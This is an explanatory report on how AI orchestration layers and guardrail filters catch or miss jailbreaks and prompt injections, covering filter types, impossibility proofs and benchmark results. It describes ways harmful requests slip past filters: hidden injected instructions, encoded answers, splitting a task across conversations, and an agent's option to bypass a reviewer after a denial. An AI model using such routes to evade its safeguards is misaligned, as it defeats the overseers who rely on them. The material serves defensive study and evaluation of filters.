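# Jailbreaks and harmful outputs that pass through AI orchestration layers

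## What an AI orchestration layer is and where it checks for harm

An AI orchestration layer, which engineers also call middleware, is the software between users and AI models that routes requests, runs checks, calls tools and assembles answers. When someone types a question into a chatbot or coding assistant, other programs almost always process the text and add material to it before the model receives it, and they often inspect the answer before it appears. In larger products, one model, the orchestrator, plans a task and assigns parts of it to sub-agents.

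Much of this software exists for speed, cost or convenience, and some for safety. A filter is a check outside the main model that judges text and allows or blocks it. An input filter reads prompts and an output filter reads answers; products often call either one a guardrail. A pipeline is the main model plus the filters and code around it. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an AI system produce content or actions that its rules forbid. To do harm in a real product, it has to get through the rest of the pipeline as well as the model. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, objected that earlier evaluations had attacked models alone and ignored the filters that deployed products put around them.

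### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an office worker asks her company's AI assistant to read a supplier's web page, summarise the delivery terms and email the summary to a colleague.

The request first reaches a gateway, ordinary web software that identifies the account, enforces usage limits and picks a model. The gateway can reject an account, but it usually does not evaluate the text. Account information can still affect how later stages handle the request. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers the safeguards for the company's Astra model, describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

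Next, the input filter reads the worker's message, sometimes with the earlier conversation. It cannot read the supplier's page because the system hasn't fetched it yet. In NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software library for adding checks to AI products, an input check can reject the message, which stops all further processing, or alter it, for instance by masking personal data, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*. Rejecting a message at this point saves computation because the main model never runs.

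The main model receives the most context, including the developer's standing instructions, the conversation, the new message and, later, the contents of the web page. It may itself refuse the request. If it goes ahead, it plans to fetch a page, write a summary and send an email. When an orchestrator divides the work, a sub-agent may receive only its own part, without the request that explains what the part is for.

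A language model cannot send an email by itself. It writes a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to run a program, search or other action, and the software carries it out. The software can check for harm before and after the action, and NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* lists both points. Before the action, it can examine the name of the tool and the details of the request, such as the address and body of the email. Afterwards, it can examine what came back. If the action was to open a supplier's web page, that includes whatever the supplier, or someone who has tampered with the site, wrote on the page.

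The output filter checks the answer meant for the worker. It can block the answer, edit it or replace it with a standard refusal, but it cannot unsend the email. Some products stream the answer, showing it as the model writes it, so part of the text may be on the screen before any check has covered the whole answer.

Few products check for harm at every step. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five places to check (input, retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, tool calls and output) and notes that input and output checks are the most common. The software company Red Hat also ships NVIDIA's library, NeMo Guardrails. According to Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, the standard chat endpoint checks input and output, and developers can send retrieved or tool material to a separate endpoint for checking.

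A 2026 consumer product from the AI developer Anthropic has a fuller arrangement. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems trained to sort text, on every request to its models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers review everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The block may come before the answer starts or partway through it. By default, Anthropic's apps then rerun the request on Opus, a less capable model, and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Opus has its own safety systems, and Anthropic describes similar blocking and switching for Opus 5 and 5.5. Companies that use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the switch themselves.

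### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and refusals

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material an AI system reads, such as a web page, that the system follows against the wishes of its user or developer. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's software asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The model may follow that instruction. According to David C, this is because a language model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates the developer's instructions from the applicant's data. Engineers fixed a similar weakness in databases by enforcing that separation, but he doubts that anyone will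 fix this one the same way.

People often mix up the two terms, as the software developer Simon Willison complained in a March 2024 post, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024). The plainest difference is that in a typical jailbreak the user works against the developer's rules, whereas in an injection like the CV example a third party, who may have no access to the product, works against the user. An input filter that checks only the recruiter's message will miss the injection because the message itself is harmless.

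An attack can be both an injection and a jailbreak. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 116 attacks and 63 defences for AI agents, separate the route an attack takes from what it tries to achieve. They count an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy and leads to forbidden text, reasoning, storage or action. By that rule, the hidden line in the CV is an injection but not a jailbreak, because the applicant has only manipulated a permitted task, scoring applications. A hidden line that made an assistant send out files its policy protects would be both.

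A second confusion is about what causes a refusal. When a chatbot declines a request, the model may have been trained to decline it, or a separate filter may have triggered a stock refusal. Xin and colleagues call these model-level and system-level defences. Trained refusals are part of the model wherever it is used, and changing them requires more training. An outside filter can be changed overnight, but it protects only the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A test result for this model would mean little unless the tester said which form was tested.

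### When a jailbreak has succeeded

Xin and colleagues write the pipeline as a formula. Let $P$ be the prompt and $\text{LLM}(P)$ the model's answer to it. A filter takes in text and returns it unchanged if it looks safe; otherwise it returns nothing, or a fixed reply. The whole pipeline is then

$$\text{Filter}(\text{LLM}(\text{Filter}(P)))$$

with the input filter innermost and the output filter outermost. Write $\text{Filter}_{\text{bin}}$ for the filter's bare verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, and let $G$ be the harmful goal the attacker has in mind. A jailbreak succeeds end to end only if all of these hold:

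$$\text{Filter}_{\text{bin}}(P) = 0, \qquad \text{Filter}_{\text{bin}}(\text{LLM}(P)) = 0,$$

$$\text{Judge}\big(G,\ \text{Filter}(\text{LLM}(\text{Filter}(P)))\big) = 1.$$

An attack succeeds when both filters allow the exchange and the output is harmful. The judge in the last condition is part of the experiment, not the product. It is a grader, usually another language model, that compares the output with the goal. Without that condition, a prompt that passed both filters but that the model refused would count as a success.

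*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of jailbreak filters, states the same condition for a product with one filter. It also defines the attacker's aim as a probability, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. An attacker who can send a prompt twenty times needs it to work only once, so testing each prompt once can understate the risk.

Three rates recur in the research, and a hypothetical test shows how they relate. A tester sends 100 harmful requests to a product with its filters on. The input filter flags 70, and the output filter flags the answers to 12 of the other 30. That leaves 18, so the pass rate, the share of harmful requests that get by both filters, is 18%. The model refuses 11 of those 18, so the tester receives 7 harmful answers, and the attack success rate is 7%. When the tester turns the filters off and sends the same 100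 requests, 40 get harmful answers, and the attack success rate rises to 40%. Finally, the tester turns the filters back on and sends 200 harmless requests, and the filters flag 6. The false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the filters flag, is 3%.

The gap between pass rate and attack success rate can be wide. When Wang and colleagues put one filter, Llama Guard, in front of the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it let through 70% of the jailbreak attempts, yet only 23% produced harmful answers. Without the filter, the model gave harmful answers to 24%, so the low success rate was due almost entirely to the model's own refusals.

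A low attack success rate is also easy to achieve if nobody checks how many harmless prompts a filter blocks. In a test by Mia and colleagues, a filter called Prompt Guard reduced the rate to zero but blocked all 250 harmless prompts.

Figures from different papers are rarely exactly comparable. Wang and colleagues compute the pass rate for one filter at a time, while Xin and colleagues compute it across input and output together. The papers also grade answers differently. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the fives, while Mia and colleagues counted any answer that gave the requester actionable help.

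### Kinds of filter

Wang and colleagues sort filters along six dimensions.

| Dimension | What varies |
|---|---|
| Intervention stage | The filter acts before the model runs, while it runs, or after it has answered |
| Technical paradigm | It uses fixed rules such as keyword lists, a trained classifier or statistical test, or another language model |
| Safety granularity | It judges single words or fragments, a whole prompt or answer, or a whole conversation |
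| Reactiveness | It inspects the text as it stands (static), or alters the text, for example by paraphrase, to disarm an attack (dynamic) |
| Applicability | It needs access to the model's internals, or works from outside |
| Explainability | It gives reasons for its verdict, or only the verdict |

Filters that act while the model runs need access to its internal signals, so a company that rents a model over the internet can generally filter only prompts and answers. A filter on answers has to wait for the model to produce one. Wang and colleagues compared filtering prompts and filtering answers with the same detection model, and found that filtering answers was slower every time. Keyword rules need almost no computing but miss anything phrased in a new way. Language models used as filters can interpret far more but need much more computing.

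This scheme fits chatbots best. For agents, Mia and colleagues group defences by the part of the system they protect: the model and its reasoning, the context and memory, the planning, the tools, and the messages between agents. Some defences in the later groups work differently from the usual filters. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments, using fixed rules and no language model. Messages between agents are the least protected. Mia and colleagues found systems that monitor agents or have them check one another's work, but none that enforces general rules about what each agent may say to another.

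The older kinds of filter predate mass-market chatbots. Moderation services such as the Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation tool, both described in 2022 papers, run classifiers that estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. Jailbreaks prompted many new designs in 2023. Some measured how improbable a prompt was as ordinary language, which caught gibberish attacks but missed fluent ones. Another, Self Defense (August 2023), asked a language model whether an answer was harmful, an early use of a general model as a judge. NeMo Guardrails, which NVIDIA released in April 2023 and described in a paper that October, is more a framework for arranging checks than a filter. Llama Guard, released that December, is a language model retrained to name the category of harm in a text, and it can read an answer together with the prompt that led to it.

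Among later designs, Prompt Guard (July 2024) is a very small classifier meant to run in real time, while GuardReasoner (January 2025) writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a judge model that takes a written policy along with the text, so developers can change the rules by editing a document. OpenAI first built this approach for its own use. In *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that the reasoning can take a lot of time and computing.

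Trained classifiers also need less computing than before. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports a system that uses one-fortieth of the computing of the company's baseline classifier.

By 2026 the large developers were combining most of these kinds of defence. OpenAI lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model and detection after the fact. It added activation classifiers, which read a model's internal signals, with GPT-5.6. For Astra it added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. Anthropic lists classifiers, limits on who gets access, safety training and offline monitoring. These are the companies' descriptions of their own defences, so they show what is installed but give little evidence of how well it works.

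### Three ways the layer fails

Harmful material gets through an orchestration layer when a check misclassifies it, the check does not receive it in time, or nothing enforces the check's result. These failures can look identical to a user, who cannot tell from a forbidden answer whether a filter misclassified the prompt or never ran. Usually only the product's logs can show which happened.

In the most familiar case, the filter has the relevant text but wrongly classifies it as safe, perhaps because the attacker has disguised the request or written it in a language the filter handles badly. Developers can reduce such misses by blocking anything that is not clearly harmless. Anthropic calls the extra blocked content a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that it would block more legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*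 acknowledges that biologists in particular would have many ordinary questions blocked and sent to a weaker model.

Even a better classifier cannot catch harmful content that never reaches it. Mia and colleagues point out that a check on the user's first message misses whatever arrives later through retrieved documents, memory, tool results or other agents, and that a check on the final answer cannot undo an earlier tool call or memory entry. They tested an agent built from two small models on a benchmark of harmful agent tasks. Under an attack aimed at the planning stage, graders marked 91% of the agent's plans as unsafe, up from 26% without the attack, but only 12% of final answers were harmful. A defence called Self-Eval then cut harmful final answers to zero, but 94% of the plans were still unsafe, so anyone who checked only the answers would have judged the defence a complete success.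 An unsafe plan is not itself an unsafe action, and the graders had marked most of the agent's task-related tool use as unsafe even before the attack.

Enforcement fails when a check correctly flags harmful content but the surrounding software doesn't block it. A filter returns a label, and other code has to act on it. OpenAI explicitly leaves this step to developers, who decide "how, if at all, to use" the output of gpt-oss-safeguard. Developers must also decide whether the system lets content through (fails open) or stops it (fails closed) when a check is down, late or returns an error. Enforcement also fails when an agent can reach a tool by a path that bypasses the check, a gap Mia and colleagues note in Progent.

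An AI agent may keep trying to take an action after a check has blocked it. OpenAI tested this by starting Astra on office tasks just after an automatic reviewer had denied one of its actions. The model could stop, look for a safer way, retry something similar, or exploit a poor configuration to bypass the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to bypass it, but the option existed because a denial restricts an agent only as far as the software enforces it.

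## What proofs say about the limits of filtering

Since 2023, several research groups have published proofs that filters must fail somewhere. A proof can cover every possible attack if its assumptions hold, whereas a test covers only the attacks that someone thought to try. The proofs rest on quite different assumptions, some of which describe real products much better than others.

### Guardrails and Gödel's theorem

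The broadest claim, made by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it. Vassilev, a senior scientist, argues this in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). The magazine IEEE Security & Privacy published the article in May 2026, and the following month NIST presented it as a mathematical proof that builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 work.

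Gödel showed that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev treats guardrails as such a set of rules. He imagines a checker program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. He then applies Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's argument, which concerns the length of computer programs.

Write $\ell(x)$ for the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt $x$, and pick a large number $n$. Only finitely many programs have length $n$ or less, and each prints at most one prompt. Forbidden prompts are infinite in number, since anyone can pad one with harmless words to make a longer one. So $\ell(x) > n$ is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Now suppose the checker accepted a proof of this for some particular $x$. A search program could work through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs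 until it found that $x$, and then print it. The search program has to contain the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, plus a fixed amount of code, $c$. For large $n$,

$$c + \log_2 n < n,$$

so a program shorter than $n$ prints $x$ after all, which contradicts the proof. The checker can therefore never confirm $\ell(x) > n$ for any of these prompts, although it is true of infinitely many.

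Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The checker cannot confirm a fact about program length, but a filter doesn't need that fact to recognise a forbidden prompt. The search program even runs through the forbidden prompts one by one, which presupposes some way of identifying them. The conclusion also doesn't follow from there being infinitely many forbidden prompts and finitely many rules, because a single rule against a certain word blocks infinitely many prompts. A guardrail that blocks everything is also finite, and nothing gets past it, so any true version of the claim would have to require that harmless prompts get through, which the theorem doesn't do.

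Vassilev adds a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. Someone could in principle label every such prompt in advance, but he argues that Earth doesn't have enough resources to do it. That is true, but the argument is about resources and doesn't depend on Gödel's work. His informal argument, that human language is ambiguous and filtering often depends on guessing the user's intent, is stronger than the theorem. A question about how people break the encryption that banks use might come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief.

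### Judging what a text means

An earlier paper, *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), started from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general method can correctly tell, for every program, whether it behaves that way just by reading its text. A malware filter has to judge what code would do when run, so no filter can be right about all code. Rice's theorem fits the problem better than the theorem in Vassilev's proof because it applies directly to the question the filter has to answer.

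The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not strictly apply to real ones. They point instead to virus scanning, where judging what hostile code will do has remained hard in practice. The theorem also covers only programs and step-by-step instructions that work like programs, so it does not establish whether a filter can recognise a threatening letter.

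Rice's theorem rules out a filter that makes no mistakes, but it still allows a cautious one. A commenter on the forum post *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* points out that an analyser may answer "secure", "insecure" or "uncertain". A filter that blocks everything it is uncertain about could stop all malware, but it would also block some harmless code. Developers can therefore choose which kind of mistake to make, as Anthropic did when it enlarged the safety margin for Fable 5.

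### A filter with less computing power than the model

A filter runs on every request, so it has to be fast and use little compute, and most filters are much smaller than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, based a proof on this gap in computing resources. If a text takes a long calculation to understand, the model may have time to work out what it means while the filter does not, and the text can look harmless to the filter.

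The proof, which the ICLR conference published in 2026 under the title *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, rests on four premises:

- The filter is far weaker than the model. If the model can take $t$ steps, the filter gets fewer than about $t^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, for example, a model that can take a million steps would have a filter limited to under a thousand. Only steps that must follow one another count, so running the filter on more processors does not help.
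- Some puzzles are quick to make but slow to solve, and have no shortcut. Cryptographers have good candidates for these "time-lock puzzles", but their security rests on unproved assumptions.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
- The filter cannot see inside the model. Its developers may have tried out prompts on the model beforehand, but in use the filter sees only text.

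Under these premises, there is a model that gives harmful answers to prompts the filter can barely distinguish from harmless ones, and an attacker can produce such prompts quickly.

The words "there is a model" matter because Ball and colleagues construct that model for the proof, by adding a hidden mode to an ordinary one. Greg Gluch, a co-author, lectured on the proof at MIT in April 2026. The lecture notes, *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), state that it does not show that any given deployed model can be jailbroken. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further and presents the result as holding for any current or future filter-based system.

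Ball and colleagues answer that an outsider who filters a closed model needs a filter that works whatever is inside the model. That is a fair reply where a regulator or a customer distrusts the developer, but it has less force for a company that trains both the model and the filter and can test them together. The size of the gap in computing power between the model and the filter also matters. Ball and colleagues compare Llama Guard 4, with about 12 billion parameters, to the much larger GPT-5 and Gemini. But the proof does not clearly cover, for example, a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power, because $t/10$ eventually outgrows $t^{\varepsilon}$ as $t$ increases.

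The researchers' experiments give the theory some support. They sent 1,097 known jailbreak prompts to two small filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts so that they took extra work to read, Llama Guard 2 let through between 66% and 88%. That increase fits the idea of a resource gap, but a gap doesn't explain the failures on the original prompts, which were in plain language. Both filters had the computing power to read those prompts and misjudged many of them.

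The proof doesn't cover a filter as strong as the model. The lecture notes set this case aside because anyone who had such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and because the filter might behave just as badly. Neither reason is decisive for a company that mostly trusts its model. It could run a second copy solely to check the first, though this would add delay and might come close to doubling the computing bill. The notes add that an attacker might still fool the second copy with text written for that purpose. Ball and colleagues conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, but their proof shows only that a much weaker filter can fail, which doesn't establish that an equally strong one would work.

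Ball and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical filter can spot harmful prompts if the model and the attacker share a secret, even if the filter has extra computing power. For the model to share a secret with the attacker, someone would have to have deliberately sabotaged it.

Checking the model's internal activations may take less compute, because checks such as OpenAI's activation classifiers can reuse the work the model has already done in processing a prompt. The proof does not cover these checks, and neither do the proofs by Glukhov and colleagues.

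### Filters that read answers

Checking the output helps when the harm is visible in the text. If a model responds to a disguised request with plain instructions for making a weapon, an output filter can check those instructions even if the prompt was hard to interpret. Ball and colleagues accept this, writing that output filters are "trivial to construct" where harm is easy to judge.

The proof about output filters concerns harm that is hard to judge. One example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. The proof assumes a true measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter has access to, and that may take far longer to compute than either has time for. A filter can then fail even if it has more computing power than the model. This seems a reasonable worry about complicated advice, but it has little bearing on the plainly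 forbidden content that most filters are meant to catch.

A user could also ask for the answer itself in disguised form. Glukhov and colleagues prove a second result about this case, for texts of limited length. They assume that the model can encode its answer, that the user may be able to decode it, that the filter does not know the code, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden when encoded. Any innocent-looking answer might then be a forbidden one in code, so a filter has to allow everything or nothing.

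The strict result requires a filter to block any output that might be harmful. A filter would then have to block a weather report, because some user could have a code in which it spells out a recipe for poison. Real filters judge how likely harm is. They can also read the prompt together with the answer, as Llama Guard does, and may notice the request for a code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover filters that look at both.

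### Rewriting prompts instead of blocking them

Some defences alter a suspicious prompt and pass it on to the model. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on these, and a computer has checked the proof. Let $f(x)$ be a score for how far the model's response to prompt $x$ departs from what is acceptable, with scores below a threshold $\tau$ counting as safe. The defence $D$ turns each prompt into another. It cannot have all three of these properties:

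- similar prompts get similar rewrites (continuity);
- safe prompts stay as they are, so $D(x) = x$ whenever $f(x) < \tau$;
- every rewritten prompt is safe, so $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for all $x$.

The defence leaves every safe prompt unchanged. If a series of safe prompts approaches a prompt $z$ at the threshold, then by continuity the defence must leave $z$ unchanged too. But $f(z) = \tau$, which is not below the threshold. The argument requires the space of prompts to be connected, with no gap between the safe ones and the unsafe ones.

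A prompt exactly at the threshold is borderline and may be harmless, but Bhatt and colleagues show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through if the score rises steeply enough there. This result does not apply to most filters in use. A filter that blocks prompts is not continuous, because it may pass one prompt and refuse a nearly identical one, and the paper explicitly excludes classifiers that reject prompts, along with output filters and human review. For a finite list of prompts, it proves only that a complete defence must give the same result for at least two different prompts, which ordinary filters do by design whenever they return a standard refusal.

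### Harmless pieces of a harmful whole

More computing power does not help a filter that never sees the whole request. Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who asks for parts of something forbidden in separate conversations, then combines them. Their example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each of its functions can also have ordinary uses. A filter could classify every part correctly and still fail to prevent the harm, because only the user knows how the parts fit together.

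The user does need to know how to divide the task and reassemble the results. If that is the hard part, the model has contributed little. In the extreme case, a model will give anyone the letters of the alphabet, but only someone who already knows the forbidden text can arrange them into it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the risk has to be assessed case by case. In products with several agents, an orchestrator may divide the task and reassemble the results itself, in which case the user needs less skill.

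Monitoring a whole account instead of a single conversation would link some of the pieces, but a user could still split them across several accounts or AI products.

### Knowing that a failure exists and finding one

A proof that some prompt gets through doesn't identify the prompt. Vassilev stresses that his proof gives attackers no recipe, and it doesn't show how much work it would take to find such a prompt. An attack that is possible in theory can also be far from practical. Glukhov and colleagues prove that even if a filter allowed only two possible answers, a user could in theory extract a forbidden text one binary digit at a time, in separate conversations. At eight digits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 conversations, and ordinary usage limits would probably stop the user long before the end.

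Ball and colleagues prove that an attacker needs to do little work, but only against the model they constructed. For a real product, only testing can show how much work it takes to find a jailbreak.

In NIST's account of his work, Vassilev recommends that developers keep red teams (testers who act as attackers) constantly searching for new jailbreaks, and update the guardrails against whatever they find. He also recommends that developers prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new jailbreak take more resources than attackers have. He compares this to ordinary software, where finding and using an unknown flaw has often taken the resources of a state.

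The comparison is encouraging, but Vassilev himself points out that AI systems differ in taking ordinary language as input, which gives attackers far more ways to hide what they want. He also warns that once attackers find a weakness in one company's system, they soon exploit it in others that share it. An update may stop a known prompt, but his proof doesn't show that new ones will become harder to find.

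Glukhov and colleagues also draw on computer security, where engineers have long managed problems they cannot fully solve. They recommend monitoring users and controlling which people and programs can access which tools and data. *Position* (2024), a later version of their paper, proposes fixed rules about the form of a text, which can give guarantees that judgements about its meaning cannot. The strictest rules would allow only inputs and outputs approved in advance, leaving the model little more useful than a lookup table. Limits on tools usually preserve more of the model's usefulness. If an office assistant has no means of sending email outside the company, a jailbreak cannot make it do so, even if the filter misses the prompt.

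## Benchmark tests of known jailbreaks against filtered models

A benchmark runs the same prompts through several systems so that researchers can compare the results. In a December 2025 benchmark, Xin and colleagues ran ten published jailbreak methods against seven models while six filters checked the prompts and answers.

They drew on five existing collections of prompts. After removing near-duplicates, they had 417 harmful requests in ten categories, and they paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a bomb-making tutorial with one for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved. The pairs help to show whether a filter detects harm or just reacts to an alarming subject.

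Five of the models were small and free for anyone to download, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The filters were OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, InjecGuard (a variant of Prompt Guard meant to raise fewer false alarms), GradSafe (which reads signals inside a model) and o3, a general reasoning model that the researchers asked whether a text was harmful.

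The paper's main finding is that at least one of the six filters can detect nearly every attack. The paper concludes that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

### Which filters caught the attacks

The finding depends heavily on which filter was used. This table shows how each filter handled the requests without a jailbreak, and how long it took to check a prompt and its answer.

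| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 0.455 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.028 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.219 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.030 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

The paper's text gives the times in milliseconds, but its table gives them in seconds. Seconds must be right, because a large reasoning model cannot answer in seven milliseconds.

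Prompt Guard flagged every harmless request, as it did in the test by Mia and colleagues, so its near-perfect record against jailbreaks is little evidence that it can tell them apart from harmless requests. It may have flagged so many partly because Xin and colleagues added together its separate scores for jailbreaks and injected instructions. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) found in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that Prompt Guard flagged only 0.6% of harmless prompts, although their prompts were mostly everyday questions.

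If Prompt Guard is excluded, the finding depends mainly on o3's results. o3 never let through more than 9% of the prompts from any attack on any model, but it was slow and flagged one harmless request in seven. It also cost just under a cent per exchange, or $960 a day for a product with 100,000 daily exchanges. Llama Guard was about 250 times faster, but it let through between zero and 48% of prompts, depending on the attack and the model. OpenAI's moderation service let through up to 81% of the prompts from one attack that encodes its requests.

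Developers have to choose filters without knowing which attacks they will face. Using all six filters and blocking anything that any of them flags would stop nearly every jailbreak, but it would also block every harmless request in the test. Without Prompt Guard, the combination would still block at least 14% of the harmless requests, because o3 alone blocks that many.

The attacks were also designed to beat a model, not the filters, and Xin and colleagues acknowledge that filters do best against attacks of this kind. One of the ten is called Adaptive, but it adapts to the model. The term usually refers to attacks that adapt to the defence they face, which are a much harder test.

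The choice of target model also affects a filter's score. Llama Guard flagged 87% of the prompts that an attack called PAIR produced for Mistral-7B, but only 38% of those it produced for GPT-4o. PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewriting a request until the target complies, so a target that refuses for longer may receive subtler prompts. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) excluded such attacks from *BELLS-O*, their benchmark of 33 filters. They argue that when researchers reuse prompts optimised against one model, a filter's score reflects that model as much as the filter's ability.

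A few figures from Xin and colleagues are also impossible. In one row for GPT-4o, Prompt Guard flags 99% of prompts at the input, yet the pass rate is 29%, when at most 1% could have passed both checks. Such errors are too few to change the overall pattern, but they are a reason to check any single entry for consistency before relying on it.

### When both checks miss the same prompts

Adding an output filter to an input filter helps most if the two miss different prompts. The results for one case, Mistral-7B with the PAIR attack and OpenAI's moderation service, are consistent with one another and show how much the prompts missed by the two filters differed.

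With no filters, the attack success rate was 94%. The service flagged 73% of the prompts and 78% of the answers, so it missed 27% at the input and 22% at the output. If those misses were independent, the share getting past both checks would be

$$0.27 \times 0.22 \approx 0.06.$$

The measured pass rate was 0.18, three times as high.

Out of every 100 prompts, the input check caught 73 and missed 27. The output check flagged the answers to only 9 of the 27 missed prompts but 69 of the 73 caught ones, so most of the answers it flagged were to prompts the product would have blocked anyway.

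Some overlap is to be expected because the same service judged both texts, and it will probably handle a topic badly in the answer if it does so in the request. Refusals may account for part of the overlap, since a refusal contains nothing for an output filter to catch. But the attack failed only 6% of the time, so at most 6 of the 18 exchanges that passed can have been failed attacks. Llama Guard's misses on the same model and attack also overlapped, giving a pass rate of 9% when independent misses would have given 3%. Xin and colleagues always used the same filter at both ends, so their results do not show whether two different filters would overlap less.

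These figures also set limits on the attack success rate with the filters on. Call that rate $e$, and let $s$ be the attack success rate without filters and $p$ the pass rate. Then

$$\max(0,\ s + p - 1)\ \le\ e\ \le\ \min(s,\ p).$$

Here $s = 0.94$ and $p = 0.18$, so $e$ lies between 0.12 and 0.18. In a test with 417 harmful requests, that means about 50 to 75 harmful answers. The filter cut the success rate by at least four-fifths, but a determined attacker would still have many working prompts.

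The same bounds apply to other results, such as those for an attack called AutoDAN. It succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B only 6% of the time without filters, so its success rate with a filter on can be at most 6%. The paper marks its 45% pass rate with OpenAI's service in red, which could be misread as showing that the filter made matters worse.

### False positives and base rates

Llama Guard had the best balance in the test, flagging 96% of plain harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones. Half of the test requests were harmful, so 94% of its flags were correct. In a real product the harmful share is usually far smaller, so a much lower percentage of its flags would be correct.

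Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. At the benchmark's rates, Llama Guard flags 96 of them. It also flags 6% of the 99,900 harmless requests, which is 5,994. Only 1.6% of its 6,090 flags are correct, and anyone reviewing them would read about 62 harmless requests for each harmful one. In general, if $r$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

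$$\frac{rd}{rd + (1-r)f}.$$

When harm is rare, $f$ matters much more than $d$. In this example, replacing Llama Guard with o3 would catch three more harmful requests but block almost 8,000 more harmless ones.

The harmless requests in this benchmark are much harder to classify than ordinary traffic, though, because Xin and colleagues chose them to resemble harmful ones. The filters wrongly flagged questions about the history of bombs and a request for a poem about the Holocaust, topics that few people raise with a shopping assistant.

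*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same version of Llama Guard on 2,000 everyday instructions. It reports the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless prompts that get through. Working backwards from that score gives a false positive rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, Llama Guard would flag about 100 harmless requests in the example, and roughly half of its flags would be correct. A medical charity or a security company would probably see a rate nearer 6%, and a recipe app one nearer 0.1%.

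The response to a flag also matters. Refusing six thousand requests a day would make a product infuriating. Anthropic's apps instead fall back on a weaker model, so the same number of flags might only make them worse at some tasks.

For the many filters that produce a score, the false positive rate also depends on the threshold the developer sets for counting content as harmful. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) discusses decision models, a new group of fast, cheap classifiers from companies including OpenAI, Perplexity and Cloudflare. Saha has noticed people leaving the threshold at its default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. Saha was writing about grading AI outputs, but a live filter needs the same check. Companies are already considering decision models as live filters. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026)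 compared one family of them, Jev, with Red Hat's guardrails on safety, cost and delay.

### Decoding disguised text

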